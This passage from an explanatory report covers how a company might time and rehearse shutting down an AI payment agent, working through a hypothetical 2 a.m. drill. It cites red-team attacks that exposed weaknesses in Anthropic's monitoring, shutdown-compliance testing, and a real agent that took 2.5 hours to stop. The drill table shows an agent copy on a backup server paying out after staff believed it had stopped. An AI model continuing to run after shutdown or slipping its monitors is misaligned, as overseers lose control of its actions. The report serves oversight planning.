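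The company should not relax a trigger just because of a run of false alarms. Even if 8% of alarms are real, 20 in a row will be false nearly one time in five. The chance of such a run falls below the usual 5% threshold only at 36 in a row, about four months' worth. Before relaxing the trigger, the company should also test the new setting on old records to see which real faults it would have missed.

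### The lack of published drills

No AI company seems to have published a shutdown drill with measured times. TechTarget recommends controlled drills that measure response time and confirm that credentials stop working, but gives no figures. tianpan.co's *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* (2026) compares most kill switches to a fire extinguisher that people have never timed themselves reaching. This is one blogger's impression, but the lack of published timings from large companies is consistent with it.

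The publicly documented exercises do not measure how long a shutdown takes. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests whether agents comply with a shutdown request, but does not record how long they take. Axios reports that the research nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since patched. RAND has had participants play senior US officials discussing an AI crisis, but they did not practise the shutdown itself. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions scenario exercises at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, but no times from them are public.

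Real incidents fill a little of the gap. In September 2026, OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an agent, which is a measured time, but for an unplanned emergency. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. A plan to stop an AI system by cutting off grid power would have failed in both cases.

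### Rehearsing at two in the morning

The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, asks companies whether anyone would be paged within the hour if a slow attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. It also asks when they last replaced every credential "for real rather than on paper". A drill for the payment agent should include both questions.

The company first creates a fake supplier whose bank account it owns, so that wrong payments cost nothing. It switches off the monitor's automatic freeze for that supplier only, to test whether people can manage without it. Managers at the bank and the provider know that a drill is coming, but the staff on duty do not. An observer can call off the drill if a real problem occurs.

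At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, the observer makes the agent's program start paying the fake supplier once a minute. The clock runs until the payments have ended and staff know the status of each one. The limit is the 30 minutes that the company can afford at $10,000 a minute. A first drill might go like this:

| Stage | Limit | Time taken | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 minutes | 9 minutes | Nothing |
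| Checking | 10 minutes | 22 minutes | The supervisor did not answer, and the deputy's login had expired |
| Decision | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | Nothing |
| Sending the order | 2 minutes | 6 minutes | The bank asked for a code that was locked in the office |
| Settling | 3 minutes | 13 minutes | A copy of the agent kept paying from a backup server |
| Total | 30 minutes | 52 minutes | |

A real fault would have cost $520,000. Until a later drill goes better, the company must cap payments at about $5,700 a minute to stay within its $300,000 limit. The expired login is the easiest problem to fix, and having deputies log in once a month would catch it. The copy on the backup server is more worrying, because staff would have believed the agent had stopped had the observer not been watching the fake supplier's account.

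The drill should continue after the agent stops. The observer asks the deputy to pay one urgent bill by hand, which may reveal that the only person who knew how has left the organization. On Monday, staff take the agent through the restart procedure to check whether they saved the right logs and can reach the people who must approve the restart.

One good result proves little, because if the person on call is slow to answer one time in ten, a single drill has a 90% chance of missing the slow case. The company would need 22 drills for a 90% chance of catching it. Nobody will run 22 full drills a year, but a phone call on a random night each week takes little effort, and 22 of those take about five months.
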